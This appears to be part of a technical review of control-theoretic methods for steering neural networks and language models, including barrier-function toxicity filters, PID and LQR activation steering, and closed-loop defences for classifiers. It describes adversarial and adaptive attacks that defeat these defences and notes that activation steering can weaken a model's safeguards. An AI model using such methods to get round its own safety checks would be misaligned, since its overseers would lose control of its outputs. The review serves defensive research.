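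Their tool is a barrier function, a function h that is positive while the constraint holds and zero at the limit. Here h = γ − score, so h is the score's clearance below the threshold. The controller has to keep the clearance from shrinking too quickly. A simple version of the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −h.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a score of 0.3, the clearance is 0.2 and may shrink at a rate of at most 0.2. At a clearance of 0.05, the maximum rate is 0.05. The score can approach the threshold but must slow down as it does, and it never crosses.

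Silvestre and colleagues place one extra token in front of the prompt and let the controller adjust it as it passes through the layers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Users of language models already add fixed prefixes to discourage toxic replies, but this prefix would change in response to the state of the other tokens.

The controller cannot immediately affect the rate dh/dt. Its input u sets the velocity of the prefix token, whose position influences the velocity of the last token because attention mixes information between tokens. The last token's position determines the score. The input therefore first appears in the second derivative of the clearance, much as the force on a car changes its acceleration before its speed or position.

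A system with two numbers has the same structure. Let x₁ be the position of the prefix token and x₂ the score, with

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₁, and a threshold of 1.

The clearance is h = 1 − x₂, and its rate of change is −x₁, which does not contain u. To bring u in, one defines a second function,

h₁ = dh/dt + h = 1 − x₂ − x₁.

If h₁ never becomes negative, the barrier condition holds. The controller can ensure this by applying the same kind of condition to h₁, dh₁/dt ≥ −h₁, which works out as

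u ≤ 1 − x₂ − 2x₁.

With x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.2, the input may be at most 0.1. If x₁ is 0.6 instead, the score is still half the threshold, but h₁ is −0.1, which means the score is rising too fast for the proof to apply. Likewise, a prompt to the language model must start with both an acceptable score and an acceptable rate of change.

### Why one token is enough, for almost every choice of weights

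The controller also works only if the prefix token has some influence on the last one. Silvestre and colleagues describe this influence with a matrix, and the controller can push the last token in any direction if the matrix's determinant is not zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the attention weights, meaning that it equals its own power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Silvestre and colleagues give one example, with attention spread evenly over all the tokens, in which the determinant is not zero, so it is non-zero for almost every choice of weights.

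The other main condition is that the classifier's score must have a non-zero slope at the threshold and beyond it, within the region the proof covers. If the score were flat there, moving the last token slightly would not change it. Under these conditions, some input always satisfies the barrier condition, and Silvestre and colleagues conclude that their change to the model is "sufficient to ensure that the output never becomes toxic".

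Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* that the statement about "almost every choice of weights" holds for each fixed state of the tokens separately, and that the exceptional weights may differ from state to state. For example, at any fixed state y, the expression a − y is non-zero for every weight a except one, but for any fixed weight a, it is zero at the state y = a. A trained model has fixed weights and passes through many states, so somebody has to check the condition for that model throughout the region its states may visit. The same kind of check limited Yang and colleagues to a few dimensions.

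A nonzero determinant can still be very small. In the example with evenly spread attention, the prefix token's influence is inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text doubles the size of the input needed for the same effect.

Silvestre and colleagues' result does not pass the three-part test. It has a criterion (a score below γ) and a proof that suitable inputs exist, but no set of disturbances or modelling errors. The range of possible weights cannot serve as an uncertainty set because the controller would have to know the actual weights to compute its input. Silvestre and colleagues also leave the design of the controller "outside the scope of this paper" and report no experiments. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies barrier filters to a full-size model, Llama 3, but those filters act on the choice of tokens, not on the hidden states.

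### Keeping a margin from the threshold

The barrier condition permits a score of 0.499 when the threshold is 0.5, and at that point a tiny error in the model or the classifier is enough to cross it. Singh and colleagues keep the prefix token and the equations but require a minimum clearance, the margin ε. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the clearance h falls towards the margin:

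V = log(h / (h − ε)).

They also choose a target clearance h_c, larger than ε, and require

dV/dt ≤ −β·(V − V(h_c)).

V then stays finite, so the clearance never falls to ε. In their simulation, γ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and β is 2. At a clearance of 0.2, V is 0.69, while its value at the target is 0.41, so V has to fall at a rate of at least about 0.58. There, V falls by 5 for each unit of extra clearance, so the clearance has to grow at a rate of at least 0.115. The simple barrier condition would have allowed it to shrink. Above the target, this condition also allows the clearance to shrink, for example at a rate of up to 0.28 when it is 0.4.

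Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. They assume that the starting state satisfies a condition on its rate of change, as before, and that the tokens stay in a region where the prefix token can influence the score.

To find the input, the filter solves a small quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance subject to a linear inequality. The distance is between the input and a nominal one that the designer would otherwise apply. The solution has the same form as LiSeCo's correction,

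u = u_nominal + max(0, shortfall / ‖g‖²)·g,

where the shortfall is the amount by which the nominal input misses the requirement and g measures the input's effect on h₁. If the shortfall is 1 and g has a length of 0.5, the correction has a length of 2. If the length of g is only 0.01, the correction has a length of 100. The theorem places no limit on the size of the input, and Singh and colleagues do not claim the guarantee for a controller that has one.

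### The disturbance budget

Singh and colleagues go beyond the earlier barrier result by allowing an unknown disturbance of size δ to add itself to the input. A designer who knows δ, and the largest length L that g can have, can tighten the inequality by L·δ and keep the full guarantee. Without tightening, the clearance still has a guaranteed minimum above ε as long as δ does not exceed a budget. For the settings in their simulation, the budget is

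δ* = w / L,

where w is the fastest recovery that the filter ever demands between the margin and the target. The formula for V gives w ≈ 0.117 with these settings. If L were 1, a disturbance of 0.1 would be within the budget and would lower the guaranteed clearance from 0.3 to about 0.23, provided that the clearance starts at least that high. Beyond 0.117 there would be no guarantee.

This result passes the three-part test, at least for the idealised model, because it has an uncertainty set, a criterion and a proof that covers the whole set. However, the set covers errors in how the controller moves the prefix token, a step that software can carry out almost exactly. It leaves out errors in the equations for attention, which are more worrying because they are likely to be larger and they change the speed of the last token directly, where the controller cannot cancel them at once. Singh and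 colleagues write "No theorem is claimed" for these errors and only sketch an argument.

The margin can also cover errors in the classifier. The proof differentiates the score twice, which is impossible at the kinks of many practical classifiers, so the filter has to use a smooth substitute. Suppose the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03, and the filter keeps a margin of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the substitute's score is at most 0.45 and the original's at most 0.48, which leaves a margin of 0.02. The 0.03 has to be the largest difference over all possible states of the last token, rather than an average over test texts, because the controller might push the model into the states where the two classifiers disagree most.

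### A simulation with two tokens

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows angles of up to 60 degrees, and the margin of 0.1 reduces this to about 53 degrees. They compared their filter with the barrier filter of Silvestre and colleagues in 150 runs without disturbances. They also ran 40 comparisons at each of several disturbance sizes, in which an adversary chose the disturbance.

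| Result | Barrier filter | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median smallest clearance, no disturbance | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs crossing the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Runs crossing the threshold, disturbance 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs crossing the threshold, disturbance 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The filter with a margin kept the score further from the threshold, but it used 56 times as much control effort. On a circle of radius 1, an effort of 24.2 means moving the prefix token almost four times around the circle per unit of time. A token that changed this fast in a real language model might well disrupt the text, but the simulation doesn't generate text, so it can't test this.

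In 1.3 per cent of the undisturbed runs, the clearance fell below 0.1, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues think the likely cause is that the simulation updates the input in small steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates. They did not repeat the runs with smaller steps to check this. They also say that the simulation does not yet confirm the disturbance budget.

### From the idealised model to a working one

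Real language models have a few dozen layers, so they take much coarser steps than a simulation of a differential equation usually does. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that a differential equation can approximate a layered network arbitrarily closely if the network has enough layers and each makes a small enough change. Neither barrier proof bounds the error of this approximation for an actual model. The proofs also place every token on an ellipsoid, whereas real models use a normalisation step with a separate learned scale for each component. According to Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, sphere-based results carry over when all these scales are equal, but it is only a conjecture that they do otherwise.

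The barrier proofs cover a single pass through the layers, which yields one token. The next pass begins from a new state that must also meet the starting conditions, and neither proof shows that it will. For a reply of 200 tokens, the conditions must hold 200 times. Singh and colleagues note that the filter can check the conditions before generation begins, but they do not address what to do with a prompt that fails the check. Abusive prompts seem more likely to fail than harmless ones, so the guarantee may not cover the prompts for which users need it most.

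When a model samples at random, its hidden state does not fully determine its words. The classifier in the barrier proofs scores the token that the final hidden state predicts, but the model may draw a different one. Many systems restrict the draw, for example to the k most probable tokens or to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. These rules remove improbable words regardless of meaning. If each draw had a one in a thousand chance of producing an offensive word, about 18 per cent of 200-token replies would contain at least one. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2024 tests by always choosing the most probable token.

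Singh and colleagues list separate layers, finite numerical precision and random sampling among the features that their equations leave out. They describe the guarantees as statements about the model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". They leave even applying the filter to GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to future work.

### When a score can stand in for meaning

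The score may not describe the text accurately, and better equations would not fix that. In the 2026 version of their work, Cheng and colleagues give a condition under which control of a probe's reading carries over to the output. For every possible hidden state, the reading must equal the score that an outside judge would give the text the remaining layers produce from that state. If this holds, a limit on the reading is also a limit on the judge's score.

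A linear probe is unlikely to meet this condition exactly, because the remaining layers are strongly nonlinear. The probes in the 2024 tests misclassified more than a tenth of the validation comments on average. A margin like the one Singh and colleagues propose could make up for small disagreements, but it would not help with a comment that people consider toxic and the probe classifies as almost certainly harmless. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "the intervention is only as good as our probes", and that the probes are only as good as their training data.

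One of their own examples shows such a disagreement. They gave Gemma, a small model from Google, a line of computer code and used LiSeCo to steer its continuation from English to Spanish. The model moved away from English, as intended, but it wrote the comments in the code in Portuguese.

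## Early experiments with stand-in models and perturbed inputs

While some researchers worked on proofs, others ran experiments. In the early experiments, from 2021 to 2024, they either controlled a small model that stood in for a language model or attached a controller to a real network and perturbed the network's input.

### A small model in place of a language model

Zhang and Dong (2024) claim in *Unveiling LLM Mechanisms Through Neural ODEs and Control Theory* that robust control "ensures that LLM [large language model] outputs meet specific performance criteria". However, their experiments do not control a language model.

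They start with pairs of questions and answers and convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. They then train a small network to get from the question's embedding to the answer's. The network is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), which means that it computes how fast a state h should change:

dh/dt = σ(W·h + b),

where W and b are trained numbers and σ is an activation function. A computer starts h at the question's embedding and follows the equation in small steps. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the final state and the answer's embedding.

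The first experiment measured how well the small network predicted embeddings without a controller, using six datasets that included medical and mathematical questions. After 30 passes through the data, the error on validation questions ranged from 0.009 to 0.061. It was higher than the error on training questions for every dataset, and more than six times as high for TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. These errors are the only numerical results in the paper.

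The second experiment used 20,000 question-and-answer pairs and added a control term to each step. Zhang and Dong compared four controllers, which they call LQR, model predictive control, reinforcement learning and sliding mode control.

Sliding mode control is a robust method in its standard form. The engineer picks a quantity that should be zero and pushes it towards zero harder than any allowed disturbance can push it away. Take

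dx/dt = u + w, with |w| ≤ 1,

and let u be −2 when x is positive and +2 when x is negative. The size of x then falls at a rate of at least 1, so a state that starts at 3 reaches zero within 3 units of time, whatever the disturbance does. Abrupt switching makes real actuators chatter, so engineers often use a smooth rule such as u = −2·tanh(x/φ). A constant disturbance of 1 then holds x at about 0.55φ, which is a small error if φ is small.

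Zhang and Dong use the smooth form but do not state a limit on the disturbance, so nobody can work out how strong the push has to be.

Their LQR rule also leaves out the calculation that defines LQR. The standard method finds the gain K by solving a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, which combines the plant's equations with the weights Q on errors and R on control effort. Their rule is

u = −K·(q − y)·σ(ΣQ)/(ΣR + ε),

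where y is the current state, q is the desired state, σ is here the sigmoid function and ε is a small constant. Q and R only scale the correction, through the sums of their entries, and nothing connects K to the plant. The optimality of LQR and its guaranteed margins therefore do not carry over.

### What the controllers aim for

The theoretical part of the paper defines a desired output that the controller should approach, but in the pseudocode the target q is the embedding of the question, where the state starts. A controller that held the state exactly at this target would return the question unchanged. Since training pulls the final state towards the answer, the network would have to learn to counteract the controller. The printed rules are also inconsistent, because with positive gains the sliding mode rule pulls the state towards the question while the LQR rule pushes it away.

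The printed loop for the controlled model trains on the test questions and answers as well as the training ones, updating the weights after each pair. The loop for the uncontrolled model uses only the training data. If the actual program did the same, any comparison on the test data would favour the controlled model.

The published comparison consists of five plots, one without control and one for each controller. They show the paths of the states, reduced to two dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Zhang and Dong describe the uncontrolled paths as scattered, the LQR paths as smoother and the sliding mode paths as the most orderly. They do not measure how orderly the paths are or report whether the controlled paths end closer to the correct answers. The plots cannot establish this, because a path that looks orderly in two dimensions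 can end far from the answer in the dimensions left out.

No final state is turned back into text, so there is no text to judge for quality. The work also fails the three-part test for robust control because it has no uncertainty set and no proof, and it does not measure the performance criteria named in its claim. LiSeCo, from the same year, did change the hidden states of real language models and used a separate classifier to score the text.

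### Moving hidden states back towards clean data

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues controlled real networks, beginning with image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier assign the wrong label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. In control terms, the change disturbs the network's starting state, and the layers may magnify that disturbance.

A controller needs a target to correct hidden states, but nobody knows the right hidden state for a new image. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) use the region that the hidden states of clean images occupy as the target. They ran 5,000 clean training images through a network, recorded the hidden states at several depths, and used PCA to find a flat subspace at each depth that contains most of the variation. The controller then moves the hidden states of a new image towards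 these subspaces.

Suppose that the hidden state has two numbers and that clean states lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6). A clean image has the state (4, 3), and an attacker moves it to (4.2, 4.4). The controller then moves the state to the nearest point on the clean line, (4.8, 3.6), which reduces its distance from the original from 1.41 to 1. This removes the error at right angles to the line but leaves the error along it, which the controller cannot distinguish from ordinary variation between images.

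Chen and colleagues also penalise large corrections with a weight c. If they correct each layer separately, the correction leaves a fraction α = c/(1 + c) of the error at right angles. For a network whose layers only rotate the state, they prove that after t layers

‖error‖² = α²ᵗ·‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖²,

where z⊥ is the part of the original perturbation at right angles to the clean subspace and z∥ is the part within it. With c = 0.25, α is 0.2, and three layers reduce the first part to 0.8 per cent of its original length. The second part does not shrink at all. They also give a looser bound for other linear networks, but real networks are nonlinear, and neither formula shows whether the label will be correct.

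In practice, the controller computes the corrections for all layers together. It runs the image forwards through the network, works backwards to find how each correction affects the total loss, adjusts the corrections and repeats. The calculation does not need the correct label, and the corrections depend on the image, so this is feedback control.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 20-layer network. The table gives the percentage of images the network classified correctly, first without control and then with it. The attack size is the largest change allowed to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

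| Attack | Size 2 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step that increases the classifier's error | 21 / 56 | 8 / 20 |
| PGD, many small steps of the same kind | 0 / 50 | 0 / 11 |
| CW, a search for a small change that alters the label | 8 / 75 | 0 / 76 |
| Manifold, a search within the region of clean images | 24 / 79 | 1 / 78 |

On clean images, control lowered accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it lowered clean accuracy by more, from 69 to 60 per cent, and raised accuracy under the smaller PGD attack from 0 to only 17 per cent.

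### An attacker who knows about the controller

The results depend on what the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker may have access to both the network and the clean subspaces. They argue that a successful attack would have to keep the hidden states inside the subspaces at every layer, and that finding an image that does this would take an enormous amount of computation.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attacker only needs the image to receive the wrong label after the correction. They also note that the attacks in the original tests did not use the controller.

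The later test used a newly trained network because no trained one was available. With the controller attached, the network classified 89.1 per cent of clean images correctly. The first attack used PGD at size 2 on the uncontrolled network, and the resulting images were then given to the controlled one. The controlled network classified 34.5 per cent of these images correctly, lower than the 50 per cent in the original paper but well above the 0 per cent without control.

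Next, they attacked the controlled network directly. At each step, the attack ran the controller, held its corrections fixed and calculated the image change that would most harm the corrected network. Accuracy fell to 9.5 per cent, and a stronger version lowered it to 5.6 per cent. Most of the apparent protection had therefore come from aiming the earlier attack at a different system. The controller also made classification 59 times slower in their tests.

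Croce and colleagues found similar problems in the other eight defences they studied, none of which significantly improved on a fixed network. One defence, by Kang and colleagues, includes a neural ODE layer with Lyapunov-stable resting points, which should absorb small perturbations. It classified 52.2 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 53.9 per cent for the classifier it was meant to strengthen, so a stability property inside a network does not guarantee more accurate labels.

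### PID control of text classifiers

*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022), by the same three researchers, kept the basic design and named it "self-healing". The controller still had to solve an optimal control problem for every input, and one aim of the work was to reduce the resulting delay. Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Self-Healing Robust and Fair Neural Networks via Optimal Control* (2024), presents a faster PID version as the step that makes the approach practical for large models.

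Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this version in detail in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They use language models as classifiers, so the output is a label rather than generated text. Given two sentences, the model predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Each of the three terms has its own clean subspace at every layer:

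- The proportional term compares the current hidden state with clean hidden states.
- The integral term compares the sum of the hidden states so far with the same sums for clean text.
- The derivative term compares the change since the previous layer with the changes that clean text produces.

To avoid repeated passes through the network, Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the correction. They assume that each layer only rotates the hidden state and that the three subspaces are at right angles. If the penalty c is 1, the correction leaves 50 per cent of the unwanted part at the last layer, 40 per cent at the layer before and 38 per cent at the one before that. Earlier corrections are stronger because an error there would be counted again at every later layer.

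The formula makes the controller fast. Classifying 10,000 texts with OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, took 124.1 seconds with control and 123.5 without it. The older iterative method took 757 seconds.

However, the formula's assumptions do not hold for this model. At the sixth layer, the proportional subspace has 549 dimensions and the derivative subspace has 1,535. The total of 2,084 exceeds the 2,048 dimensions of the model's hidden states, so the two subspaces cannot be at right angles to each other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are a simplification, and found that the gap between predicted and actual errors grows with the number of layers.

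The printed formula calculates the correction for a particular text from only the current hidden state. Past states affect only the choice of subspaces, so the controller is closer to a proportional one than its name suggests. The experiments also used an integral gain of zero, after a search that tried only 0 and 0.5 for each gain. Adding the derivative term to the proportional one raised accuracy by 2.35 percentage points on average, but made little difference for BERT-large, one of the larger models tested.

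Four automatic attacks replaced or altered words in ways meant to preserve the meaning. The table shows the percentage of examples OPT-1.3B labeled correctly on SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs.

| Text | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| A2T attack | 49.2 | 63.3 |
| PSO attack | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| TextBugger attack | 17.6 | 41.8 |
| TextFooler attack | 16.6 | 44.7 |

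Among the smaller models, control raised accuracy under attack by an average of nearly 10 points for those with ordinary training and about 5 points for those already trained on attacked text.

The size of the subspaces strongly affects accuracy. The main experiments kept enough dimensions to explain 99 per cent of the variation in clean hidden states. When Chen and colleagues reduced this to 85 per cent for DistilBERT, a small model, accuracy on unchanged text fell from 86 to 34 per cent, about the same as guessing among three labels.

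These are real changes in a network's output, which Zhang and Dong's experiments lack, but Chen and colleagues describe the attacks as built against the underlying classifier. TextFooler, for example, replaces words until the classifier's label changes. An attacker with access to the controlled model could keep replacing words until that model's label changed too, and the published results do not show how often this would work. Given what Croce and colleagues found for the 2021 version, the gains in the table probably overstate the protection against such an attacker.

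The gains were much smaller on Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead earlier models. Control raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-large by 1.1 points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.1. These examples may better show how control performs on difficult text in ordinary use, because nobody tailored them to the uncontrolled classifier being tested. Other researchers later used PID control to steer the behaviour of models that generate text.

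### H-infinity control of a neuron's training

Piccini (2021), in *Data Dependent Convergence Guarantees for Regression Problems in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied H-infinity design to a network's training. The main example is a single neuron with no activation function, which predicts

ŷ = d·w + b

from a data value d, a weight w and a bias b. Training changes w and b to reduce the squared error (y − ŷ)², where y is the correct value. With a learning rate α and a fixed data value, the error e = y − ŷ obeys

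de/dt = −2α(1 + d²)·e.

The error shrinks by itself at a rate that depends on d. Piccini's controller adds a false correction to the label to speed up training. If this correction makes the neuron respond to (1 + k)·e instead of e, the error shrinks 1 + k times as fast. In this simple model, a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

Piccini first designed LQR controllers for 1,000 values of d and interpolated between them, then added an integral term to remove a lasting error. The H-infinity design needed only one optimisation. In simulations with changing labels and added noise, the weights settled in about 5 time steps with the H-infinity controller and about 20 with the LQR controller that included the integral term.

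H-infinity design is robust control in the strict sense when it comes with a guarantee over an uncertainty set, which here would be the range of possible data values. Piccini states that the controller works for the whole range but supports this only with simulations. The printed gains on w and b are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the controller responds to 0.5w + b, the neuron's prediction when d is 0.5. This suggests that the design used only that value of d.

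The calculated bound is also weak. In this type of design, the engineer expresses the performance requirements as weights on the signals, and the controller meets those requirements if the gain γ is at most 1. Piccini obtained a γ of about 30,000 and expected better tuning to lower it.

The controller acts only during training, so no feedback would correct the trained neuron's predictions. Extending the design to a useful network would also require activation functions, which Piccini considers the more serious of two remaining obstacles. In the thesis, Piccini suggests handling them with integral quadratic constraints, the inequalities that Zenati and Aouf later used to certify trained controllers.

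## Benchmark tests of feedback steering in language models

Chen and colleagues used PID control on language models that assign labels. Two other groups applied control theory to the hidden states of models that write text and tested their methods on benchmarks. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used PID control in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, and Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) used LQR in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. In their own tests, both groups reduced the share of texts that a classifier labels as toxic from a few per cent to below 1 per cent on nearly every model. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from feedback. Some of the gains also came with losses in fluency or general knowledge.

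### Building a steering vector

Both methods start from a steering vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that roughly corresponds to a property such as toxicity. To build one, researchers run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, for example toxic and harmless ones, and record the hidden states at a given layer. They average each set and subtract:

r = mean(harmless) − mean(toxic).

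Suppose that the hidden state has two numbers, that the harmless mean is (4, 1) and that the toxic mean is (1, −3). The steering vector is then (3, 4). The simplest way to use it is to add a multiple of it to the hidden state z while the model is writing:

z′ = z + α·r.

With α = 0.5, steering moves every hidden state by (1.5, 2), regardless of the text's subject. Averaging removes differences in subject and wording between individual prompts, but not differences between the two sets. For example, if the toxic prompts are also shorter, the vector partly encodes length.

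The strength α is usually chosen by trial and error. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applied such vectors to models with up to 70 billion weights and warns that setting α too high can make the text degenerate or lose fluency.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that this resembles proportional control. If the harmless mean is the setpoint and the toxic mean is the current state, then r is the error, and the method adds a correction proportional to it. But a proportional controller responds to the error it measures now, whereas r is an average over prompts that researchers ran beforehand. Directional ablation, which they also classify as proportional control, is closer to ordinary feedback because it removes the part of the current hidden state that lies along the steering vector, so the correction depends on the text the model is writing.

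### The error that proportional control leaves

To analyse steering, Nguyen and colleagues follow the average gap e between the harmless and toxic hidden states from one layer to the next. If a layer multiplies small differences by A, and the controller adds a correction u before the layer acts, then

e(k+1) = A·(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k).

The disturbance w arises mainly because a layer acts differently on different prompts, so the average layer's effect does not exactly predict how the average gap changes.

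With proportional control, u = K_p·e. Take A = 1, a gain K_p of 0.5 and a constant disturbance of 0.1. The equation becomes

e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + 0.1.

The error starts at 1, falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and eventually settles at 0.2, where halving it and adding the disturbance of 0.1 gives 0.2 again. It cannot settle at zero because the correction would then also be zero and nothing would oppose the disturbance. Raising the gain to 1 reduces the final error to 0.1. A gain of 1.5 reduces it to 0.067, but the error swings above and below that value before settling. At a gain of 2, the swings never die out.

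An integral term adds K_i·s to the correction, where s is the sum of the errors at all earlier layers. With K_i = 0.1,

e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) − 0.1·s(k) + 0.1.

The sum stops changing only when the error is zero. It then equals 1, and the integral term supplies a correction of exactly 0.1, which cancels the disturbance. Before that, the error falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, then overshoots to about −0.16 at the seventh layer, because the sum has grown to almost 2 and only negative errors can reduce it. The full result for many dimensions is weaker, because the integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a correction can reach through the layer, and the error vanishes only if the layers and the disturbance settle to constant values.

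The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer and should reduce the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues found that it reduced the overshoot substantially in a simulated network with 150 layers and random weights. They also state a theorem that it never increases the first overshoot, but in the proof they compare the controllers with and without the derivative term as if both reached the peak with the same error and the same sum. The derivative term weakens the early corrections, which lets the sum grow larger. In the example above, adding a derivative gain of 0.2 increases the overshoot from 0.16 to 0.17.

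The stability proof for the integral term also has a gap, because it accounts for the size of the gain but not its sign. Nguyen and colleagues give −0.1355 to 0.1355 as the stable range of gains for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, but a negative gain would reinforce the error. In the example, a gain of K_i = −0.1 meets the theorem's conditions, yet the error eventually grows by about 15 per cent per layer. Their main experiments used no negative gains, so the mistake does not undermine the measurements, but it weakens the claim that the method comes with a guarantee.

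### PID Steering on toxic prompts

For the toxicity tests, Nguyen and colleagues added the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT, an existing method that builds its steering vectors one layer at a time. Mean-AcT corrects the toxic prompts at one layer, runs them through the next layer and measures the gap that remains there. Each model then continued 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection in which many openings tend to draw toxic replies. A classifier and a separate language model judged which continuations were toxic.

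The table shows the results without steering, with Mean-AcT and with PID Steering, averaged over ten runs. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, used here to check general knowledge.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts, classifier (%) | 4.17 / 0.68 / 0.51 | 5.80 / 1.21 / 0.72 |
| Toxic texts, judge (%) | 13.4 / 3.2 / 2.9 | 15.0 / 5.1 / 4.4 |
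| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 14.0 / 14.9 / 15.2 | 9.1 / 9.8 / 9.6 |
| MMLU score (%) | 53.1 / 51.8 / 51.3 | 65.3 / 64.2 / 64.5 |

Most of the reduction came from Mean-AcT. On Gemma, the two added terms removed fewer than two further toxic texts per thousand, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The classifier's counts support the eightfold reduction that Nguyen and colleagues report, but by the judge's count, toxicity fell by a factor of 4.6 on Gemma and 3.4 on Llama. Among the steered continuations, the judge flagged about six times as many toxic texts as the classifier did. Without ratings from human readers, it is hard to know which count is more accurate.

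A sweep over gains on Gemma-2-2B supported the integral term, as toxicity fell sharply when the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05 and changed little at higher gains. But Skifstad and colleagues later ran both Mean-AcT and PID Steering on six models and found only weak evidence that the extra terms help. PID Steering had the lower toxicity on only two of the six, by at most 0.12 percentage points. On Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT had the lower toxicity, at 0.50 per cent compared with 0.86 per cent for PID Steering. The two groups used different text-generation settings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

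Such steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, as both groups showed.

### A setpoint for each layer

Skifstad and colleagues call their method Activation-LQR. It also begins with the difference between two means, but splits it into a length μ and a direction v of length 1. In the example, r = (3, 4), so μ = 5 and v = (0.6, 0.8). The controller measures how far the current hidden state extends in this direction, β = v·z, and compares this reading with a setpoint:

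β* = λ·μ.

The user chooses one number, λ, for all layers. Multiplying by μ adapts the setpoint to each layer, since hidden states are much larger in some layers than in others.

With λ = 1, the setpoint in the example is 5. A hidden state at the toxic mean has a reading of −1.8, which is 6.8 below the setpoint. A hidden state at the harmless mean has a reading of 3.2, which is 1.8 below, so it receives about a quarter as much correction as the first. Adding a fixed vector would move both states by the same amount.

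The example also shows that the setpoint can differ from the reading of ordinary harmless text, which is 3.2 here. The controller keeps adjusting a reading even after it is good enough. With λ = 0.5, the setpoint is 2.5, so the controller would push the harmless state back towards the toxic one. LiSeCo, however, does not change a reading that is within the limit.

### Local linearity

The plain geometric correction would add the whole shortfall along v at every layer, regardless of how later layers change it. LQR can account for later layers, but it needs a linear model of each one. That model is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the hidden state entering the layer affects the one leaving it.

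Jacobians take a lot of computation, and in a nonlinear network they change with the text. Skifstad and colleagues therefore compute them only once, at the average hidden states of the harmless prompts, and reuse them for every text. Reusing them is reasonable only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way whatever the model is writing.

One test sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions that each matrix magnifies most. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers, it was about 0.5 for prompts on a single topic and lower for unrelated prompts. Random matrices, used as a baseline, were clearly less similar. The measurements support a rough linear model, with the largest errors probably in the middle layers.

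### Calculating the gains

LQR works backwards from the last layer, because the cost of an error depends on what happens to it afterwards. With one number per layer, the Riccati equations are

K(k) = A·S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + R),

S(k) = A²·R·S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + R) + Q,

where S is the future cost of an error at a layer, and Q and R are again the weights on errors and on corrections. Take A, Q and R all equal to 1, with S = 1 at the end. The last gain is 1/2 = 0.5. The cost one layer earlier is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which gives a gain of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The gain before that is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. As in the PID controller of Chen and colleagues, earlier errors receive stronger corrections. If corrections cost four times as much, the last gain drops to 0.2.

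This is the calculation that Zhang and Dong's LQR rule left out. In a real model K is a matrix, and the correction at each layer is

u = (β* − v·z)·K·v.

The controller measures v·z at every layer for each new token, so the feedback is live. Because K and v are fixed, only the strength of the correction at a given layer varies with the text, and its direction stays the same.

The result is only approximately optimal, even for a model with perfectly linear layers. Standard LQR returns a system to a path fixed in advance, while Activation-LQR defines a new target from each hidden state it measures.

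### A bound on the tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the controlled hidden states can stray from the average path of the harmless prompts. With one number per layer, a simplified version is

e(k+1) ≤ c·e(k) + ε + (L/2)·e(k)².

Here c is the factor by which the controlled layer shrinks an error. The residual ε appears because an average of several paths is not a path the model would follow. The last term accounts for the layer's curvature, which the linear model omits.

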